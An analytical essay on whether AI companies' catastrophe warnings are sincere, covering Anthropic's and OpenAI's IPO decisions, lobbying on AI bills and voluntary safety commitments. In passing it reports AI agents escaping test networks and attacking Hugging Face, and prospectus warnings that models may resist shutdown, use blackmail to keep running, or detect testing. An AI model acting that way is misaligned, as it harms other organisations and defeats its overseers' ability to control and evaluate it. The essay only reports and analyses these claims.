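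Outsiders were better able to check this claim than the one about GPT-2, because a company can test whether a reported flaw in its software exists. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also provided some evidence. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This supports the claim that the model was powerful, but doesn't show that a general release would have been dangerous.

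The danger became more believable in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They used previously unknown software flaws to escape their test networks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The agents did not run on Mythos, but they did to a real company roughly what Anthropic had said a model of this kind could do.

Anthropic kept restricting access after the excitement had passed, whereas OpenAI in 2019 simply lifted its restriction. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A firm that believed its warning would do this, but the restriction also gives Anthropic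 an exclusive product that large customers may want more because others cannot have it. The restriction must have lost Anthropic some sales and gained it some prestige, but outsiders cannot quantify either.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares. A warning was likely to fall suspiciously close to the filing whatever the motive, because Anthropic or its chief executive also issued prominent warnings in January, April and September.

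Anthropic made the prospectus public on October 26. About 28% of its pages (93 of 335) describe risks, compared with at most about 15% (38 of more than 250) in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or even use blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic also wrote that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

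US law requires a company to disclose the serious risks of buying its shares, so this warning may be less frank than it sounds. Investors can sue if the company leaves out a risk and the shares later collapse, but they lose no money if it warns of a catastrophe that never happens. Its lawyers therefore have strong reasons to add risks and few reasons to remove them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they go public.

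A sincere firm might include such a warning with probability 0.99 and an opportunist with probability 0.97. By the earlier odds calculation, an outsider who began with even odds would then put the chance that the firm is sincere at 50.5%. The number of pages doesn't measure how frightened the company is either, because Anthropic also had to explain the risks of an unusual system of control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board.

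The State of AI takes a different view of the prospectus. It argues that Anthropic used to have little to lose by talking about existential risk, since doing so helped set it apart from its rivals, whereas a prospectus exposes the company to legal liability. That liability is a good reason to rely on the document's facts, though it reveals little about the company's good faith. For example, Anthropic admitted that its models may detect when they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety. An outsider can give that admission considerable weight without knowing why Anthropic made it.

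In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives nearly the opposite impression of the filing from the headlines. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers did not expect extinction to be a strong selling point with investors. They did want to advertise AI's power, and the founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful could serve ill as well as good.

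The same mixture appears in what Anthropic wrote about AI that does AI research. According to thezvi, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. But Anthropic also warned that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic added in an amended version that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress. It did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

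An activity can be both profitable and dangerous, as deep-water oil drilling is. But investors in Anthropic are paying it to pursue the development that it warned the world about in June. On November 10 the company offered shares at $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the range. It expected to receive $84.6 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares to business partners. The share offering was the largest ever, and the company was valued at $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

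So the warnings did not prevent a very successful sale, but that doesn't show they contributed to it. Anthropic had taken in $33.2 billion in revenue in nine months, and its latest quarterly revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Growth like that could have attracted investors even if the company had never mentioned extinction.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting

Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that Altman decided against going public in 2026 because there was too much to do on safety and on cooperation between industry and governments. Altman also said it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". The comparison seems to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slowdown that same September but carried on with the company's listing.

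It seems less favourable in light of OpenAI's earlier plans. The company had said in June that a listing might "be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would likely be easier as a private company. The New York Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though it might list sooner if business went especially well. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

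OpenAI was therefore leaning towards listing in 2027 before Altman gave safety as the reason, and it did not urgently need the money. It probably gave up little by waiting, so an opportunist could have made the same decision. Altman may still have meant what he said. Safety may have been why OpenAI ruled out the early listing that Friar had left open, or he may have had several reasons and mentioned the most admirable one. The attack on Hugging Face had also made 2026 an awkward year to offer shares, since OpenAI would have had to describe the attack to buyers.

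OpenAI made a more tangible sacrifice when it moved 25% of its production engineers to security work after the attack. According to TheWrap, its president, Greg Brockman, disclosed the move at a conference in November, where Altman confirmed that OpenAI still intended to go public eventually. But even a firm that didn't care about anyone else's safety would have wanted to stop its software from attacking other companies.

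### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked them how worried they were about various dangers.

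The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. These results are strong evidence against the simple idea that fear of extinction distracts people from everyday harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers. A person can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot spend the same morning on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concern shortly after they had read a few headlines, not how years of warnings affect the choices of lawmakers, editors or charities. The distraction argument is most plausible for those choices.

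Some of the firms' own warnings also fit the argument badly. The dangers Altman listed for the Senate in 2023 were mostly immediate harms. Olson noted that by 2026 executives were talking more about jobs and cybersecurity than about the end of the world. A firm that wanted people to forget about job losses would be unlikely to predict that half of all entry-level office jobs would disappear.

### What a warning costs

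Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks people who call the warnings marketing overlook the harm to the companies. He argues that AI is already unpopular in the United States, and that politicians were using the warnings of Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. If the warnings are marketing, he concludes, they are "a massive failure". He adds that speaking out can promote the whistleblowers themselves, who may get book deals and podcast appearances, although this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

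Anthropic's record-breaking first day suggests that the failure was not massive. Even so, its November 10 offer valued the company at about half the $2 trillion that the press had reported before it began marketing the shares. Nobody can say how much of the difference, if any, was due to fear of AI. Kantrowitz also expected the warnings to encourage pauses in building data centres. Anthropic told investors that local opposition to data centres could hurt its business, but the objections it listed were about land, water, electricity and the environment. People worried about their electricity bills might oppose a data centre even without Amodei's warnings.

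The behaviour of other technology firms is better evidence that warnings hurt a firm. If talk of extinction were good for business, the largest companies should have taken it up, but most played down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

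But a warning can be bad for the industry and good for the firm that gives it. The firm keeps whatever it gains from seeming careful, while every AI company shares the cost of public fear and new rules. Suppose a warning earns one firm 3 in extra business and costs the whole industry 10. A firm with a fifth of the industry bears 2 of that cost and gains 1 overall. A firm with half of the industry bears 5 and loses 2 overall, so it would do better to keep quiet. This would explain why a young company with a reputation for safety warns while Microsoft and Amazon reassure, even if none of them is sincere.

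If that were the whole explanation, the firms would have warned less as they grew, and for a while they did. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By late 2023 he was saying that humanity was heading for "the best world ever", and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go. But in 2026, when their companies were many times larger and had far more to lose, both men began warning more forcefully than before. Even on the day his company's shares began trading, Amodei said that its "most difficult safety work" lay ahead. The attack on Hugging Face may be part of the reason, since it gave them a new cause for alarm that outsiders could examine, though Amodei's January essay and Anthropic's June paper came before it.

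## Do the firms that warn support binding rules?

A firm gives up almost nothing by calling for regulation in general, whereas a bill sets out duties and penalties and identifies the companies they fall on. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The next month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials in 2022 to spare its products the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act.

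Some critics think the firms spread fear to obtain strict rules that hurt their competitors. Others think the firms praise regulation in public and work to weaken it in private. Either practice could lead to regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying that fails or that improves a law is not capture.

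### How rules could favour the firms that ask for them

Many of the costs of obeying a law are the same for large and small companies. If tests, audits and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year, a firm with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. A large firm seeking this advantage would oppose exemptions for small developers.

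Rules can also favour one way of releasing AI over another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run or alter it. Meta has done this with its Llama models. It cannot recall copies or see how people use them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on computers they control and can cut off a customer. A law that held developers responsible for misuse would therefore be harder on Meta. A rival seeking to exploit this and a firm that sincerely feared misuse would both press for such a law and resist exceptions for open-weight models.

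A firm may also ask lawmakers to copy what it already does. If it has a safety framework, a law requiring every developer to have one would change little for the firm and make its rivals catch up. Such a firm would support the duty to write a framework but oppose letting officials decide what the framework must contain. Recommending its own methods is weak evidence of bad faith, because a sincere firm presumably thinks they are good and would recommend them too. Whether the firm accepts duties beyond its current practice is more revealing.

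A firm can benefit most simply by keeping the rules weak. A firm trying to do this would endorse a bill's aims but ask for amendments that mostly reduce its own duties.

### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others who work on AI policy. They did not approach anyone employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. In each interview they showed a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

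Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academics came up in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about how a model was trained, came up in nine. Influence through the social or intellectual status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven.

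Most of the interviewees feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said AI developers were not trying to protect a market because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now, given how much Anthropic has sold since. The other said that training runs costing billions of dollars were already a much bigger barrier to newcomers than any regulation, which is still a good argument.

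A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies might want their existing practices made law, so that competitors would have to spend money to comply and they would not. Another interviewee described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and firms' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House as attempts to set the agenda for regulation. But the researchers also heard that some companies might genuinely want to protect the public, and most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

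The counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much influence the industry gained through it. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The study also predates the main American fights over AI bills, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for than for judging what the firms did next.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to ethics washing. Seven experts drew up the list in weekly meetings over ten months. The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from articles that experts had collected and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act.

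They counted 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to influence public debate and the evasion of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. They found the argument that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of the articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people labelled each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They resolved their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a law.

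The study's list also includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, so the study provides little evidence about whether firms use fear to obtain regulation. It does show that journalists often report the opposite strategy, in which companies argue for fewer rules.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose systems, which people can use for many different tasks, should count as high-risk. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told the lawmakers.

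At a meeting in June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were concerned that the EU's proposed AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself but could be used in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that used models in high-risk ways, rather than on the models' developers.

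OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that could pass for human work. It sought exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review. It also wanted to be able to make safety updates to a system without a lengthy new assessment.

The request about updates can be defended as an improvement, since a slow assessment could delay the fix for a known fault. The exceptions narrowed the law, though drafting a job advertisement is much less dangerous than deciding whom to hire. Dropping the amendment on humanlike output clearly reduced OpenAI's obligations, because the amendment would have covered ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that a separate duty to label AI-generated content was enough.

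The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the developers of large models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The documents can't show how much OpenAI influenced this, since larger companies had made similar requests.

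OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that both the law and the technology had since changed a good deal. It had sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, so its leaders may have become more worried by then. But in May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate to require licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. It is hard to see why a company that wanted governments to license its most powerful models would threaten to leave Europe over much milder duties, unless it objected to their details.

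### California's SB 1047

The most informative test came in 2024, when the firms had to take positions on the same bill. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether the models could help cause mass casualties or highly damaging cyberattacks, and write a safety and security protocol, which is much the same as a safety framework. The bill also protected whistleblowers, and its early versions let the state sue a developer for breaking the rules even if nobody had been harmed.

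Google and Meta opposed the California bill. Google wrote that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open-weight models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. Its lobbyist Kevin McKinley called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Meta had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the burden on open-weight developers was real. The two companies' opposition is also less surprising because neither had based its public image on warnings of catastrophe as much as OpenAI and Anthropic had.

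OpenAI also opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

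OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, where he proposed a national or global agency. Federal agencies also know far more about biological and nuclear weapons than state governments do. But Altman had asked for compulsory licences, which OpenAI did not mention in the letter. It praised the voluntary commitments that firms had made to the White House and listed three federal bills it had endorsed, none of which would have stopped it from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI said the bills would support the government's AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education.

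Business groups made a similar argument. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition cited the White House commitments as evidence that its members already supported safe AI, and called for a national approach. Voluntary commitments can thus be used to argue against binding rules. Wiener responded to calls for a national approach by saying he had no confidence that the federal government would act.

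### What Anthropic asked California to change

Anthropic took a middle position, and its requests can be checked in two published letters. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all the changes it listed. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, and to consider how good their safety plans had been. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

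The committee amended the bill on August 15. Six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had requested. The table shows some of Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Effect on the bill | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict penalties before any harm occurs | Weakened it | Narrowed them, but let the attorney general seek court orders |
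| Abolish a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Weakened it | Agreed, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| Consider the quality of a firm's safety plan when deciding liability | Clarified it | Included this |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Weakened it | Kept the short deadline |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements about the plan or failure to follow it | Weakened it | Kept the broader protection |
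| Remove a duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Weakened it | Kept the duty |

Most of these changes would have reduced what the state could demand. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, and that applying its Responsible Scaling Policy to a product for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. Officials who wrote detailed rules might therefore require the wrong things. This argument is reasonable for the contents of a safety plan but less convincing for whistleblower protections. Anthropic feared that staff would use broad protections to leak trade secrets, but employees may know of a danger that their company's plan never mentions.

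A deeper problem with punishing firms after a catastrophe is that they can't lose more than they are worth. A company worth $20 billion whose model causes $500 billion of damage can lose at most $20 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the other $480 billion. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A firm that believes this has strong reason to want regulators to act before the harm occurs.

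The letters fit the theory about copying existing practice much better than the theory that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals. Anthropic told Newsom that the required protocols resembled the frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that the state should leave the details to each company. The letters do not fit the second theory because Anthropic accepted the $100 million threshold, asked for a way to raise it later, and praised the amended bill for largely exempting smaller developers.

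Another request would have helped bigger firms. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, saying it had nothing to do with catastrophe and might disrupt the market. That may be true, but Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power, had invested in Anthropic. The same conflict of interest affects its request about the rules for identifying cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements.

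Even so, Anthropic gave the bill more support than it had promised. It had said it might withhold support if lawmakers accepted only some of its changes, but it told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It said it was not certain of this, and it did not directly ask him to sign. Anthropic could easily have joined OpenAI in opposing the bill, so its lukewarm endorsement is modest evidence of good faith. Musk, whose company xAI the law would also have covered, backed the bill more plainly. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

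### Narrower laws, and a national one

Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days to report, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. The law has no equivalent of the Frontier Model Division and does not specify which safety measures a framework must contain. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

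Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. In August, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This could have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it could also have let a company replace a state duty with an agreement it had helped negotiate. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

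Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence than its position on SB 1047, because SB 53 required little that the company was not already doing. But it is still some evidence, because the law lets the state fine a company that breaks its published framework or lies about it, whereas a company can quietly drop a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic had no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill as too broad and worried that large fines could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. After the industry lobbied for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for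 a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for the act, while continuing to ask for a federal law. The version they supported kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a rule Anthropic had opposed in California.

OpenAI has favored national rules, but its proposals have differed in what they would require of AI companies. In March 2025 it proposed that the Trump administration shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On September 9, 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This was a considerable change, and it brought the company much closer to what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. It came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the company had good reason both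 to reconsider its views and to repair its reputation.

A national law could be stricter than the state laws or replace them with weaker rules. To judge OpenAI's call for a national law, an outsider would need to know which federal bill it supports, whether that bill overrides state laws, and what happens to a company that breaks it.

### Money in elections

Firms and their executives can also influence regulation by helping to elect legislators. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, set up super PACs of its own. Birhane and colleagues mistakenly refer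 to these efforts as one new super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Zuckerberg.

Leading the Future favours a single national policy and opposes candidates it thinks would burden the industry with rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not prove what OpenAI as a company wanted. They still matter, because he is one of the few people who decide what OpenAI does. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill might reasonably pay more attention to his donations than to OpenAI's stated support for the act.

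Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This cost more than signing a letter would have, and it angered people in the administration whose goodwill was valuable to the company. But the donation also gave Anthropic influence over future rules, and a company can try to capture regulation by supporting it as well as by opposing it. How strongly the donation suggests that Anthropic believes its own warnings depends on which rules those candidates would pass.

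### David Sacks's charge

In October 2025, David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. The charge spread widely in the industry and the administration, according to Daily Sabah.

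Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had supported the exemption. He also said the company preferred a uniform federal standard, but that California could not wait for Congress while AI advanced so quickly.

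Amodei's argument about customers is only partly convincing. Anthropic could want many start-ups that build apps on Claude, since they are customers, but few that train competing models. The exemption is better evidence, because a company trying to keep out new rivals would not normally ask lawmakers to exempt them. Anthropic had taken the same position on SB 1047 a year before Sacks accused it.

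A subtler version of Sacks's charge, and one harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic could benefit from laws modelled on its own framework even if it has no wish to hurt start-ups, because large rivals with weaker safety practices would have to change more. It would also benefit if the laws made business customers trust AI more. But these benefits would amount to regulatory capture only if the laws went against the public interest. Sacks would have to show that it is against the public interest to require large developers to publish their safety plans.

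Sacks invests in technology companies, some of which would prefer fewer rules. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, because the accusers seemed to be serving their own interests. An accusation can still be true when the accuser has a motive for making it, as can a warning about AI.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described it as an agreement under which the companies would police themselves. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement.

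The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor could still uncover problems a company would rather hide, but this depends on who sets the audit criteria and whether anyone publishes the results. If a company dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings, the accord gives the government no legal power to stop it.

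Signing the accord is very weak evidence that a firm's warnings are sincere, because an opportunistic firm would have been almost as likely to sign as a sincere one. Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders have played down the dangers of AI, signed the same document as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had just called for the industry to slow down.

A binding version would reveal more, especially if it included the speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei proposed in November. An enforceable limit would restrict AI that does AI research, which is central to Anthropic's business plan. None of the laws the company has supported so far restricts AI of that kind.

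## Have the firms kept their safety promises?

The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to judge, but the firms made similar promises to the Biden administration, and enough time has passed to assess those. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and rewarding outsiders who reported faults. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

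### Sixteen companies and 30 questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, which took their wording from the eight commitments. The promise to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

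The average score was 53%.

| Share of the 30 points earned | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% or 47% | Palantir |
| 37% or 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Palantir and Scale AI each have two figures because the paper's text and its detailed table disagree. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, the commitment with the lowest score, but their table gives Palantir full marks. This discrepancy also explains why the average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results.

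The companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That figure is somewhat inflated because companies that made no models for generating sound or images passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies averaged only 34% on the promise to reward outsiders for reporting faults.

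The 16 companies did best where keeping a promise also helped them sell. All of them reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list, and only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, for instance by giving them a role in approving launches.

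The study's main limit is that Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company that scored zero on a promise had published no adequate proof, but it may still have kept the promise. This matters most for model weights, since describing security measures in detail may help a thief. But for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have said more.

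The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment was so vague. A promise to "protect children" is much harder to break than a promise of a stated amount, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team.

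The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without them. The commitments gave little support to the business groups that cited them in 2024 as a reason to reject California's SB 1047, because by the end of that year the public evidence covered about half of what the average signatory had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

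Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models by level of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than it could provide those safeguards. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, points out that this could have required Anthropic to stop even if its competitors carried on.

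The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. According to Exame (translated from the Portuguese), Anthropic will now consider a delay if it is "in the lead" and judges that going ahead would "materially increase the risk of a catastrophe". Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

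Suppose Anthropic needs six months to finish the safeguards for a dangerous new model and is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to wait six months. Under the 2026 policy, it could wait four months, until it lost its lead, and then carry on with the safeguards unfinished. If it started in second place, the new condition would not require it to wait at all. The pledge to match competitors doesn't prevent this, because it sets no minimum. If every firm promised only to be as careful as the others, they could all become less careful together.

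Anthropic said it made the change because developers with weaker protections could set the pace if Anthropic alone stopped. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief scientist, told TIME that the change was not a U-turn, according to Exame. Outside the company, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* supports the argument about competitors. Its estimate, a plausible guess by the blogger, is that removing any one firm would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and perhaps not at all, because the firm's researchers and computing power would move elsewhere.

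Others thought the change would make the race worse. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives firms a reason to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more cynical. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

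Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had powerful competitors. A promise to stop regardless of competitors only means something if there are competitors. By the time Anthropic changed the promise, the models had become far more capable, so keeping it was much more likely to hurt the business. The promise had also helped Anthropic's reputation for more than two years. This doesn't prove that the original promise was insincere. The founders may have expected governments or rivals to adopt similar rules and been disappointed. But a promise that a firm can rewrite when it starts to constrain the firm is weak evidence of what the firm will do under pressure, however sincerely its leaders made it.

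Strictly speaking, Anthropic changed its promise instead of breaking it, but that distinction may matter little to a researcher who took a job there because of the promise. After Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026, the company again cited its scaling policy in its defence (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*), although by then the policy no longer contained the commitment that had made it famous.

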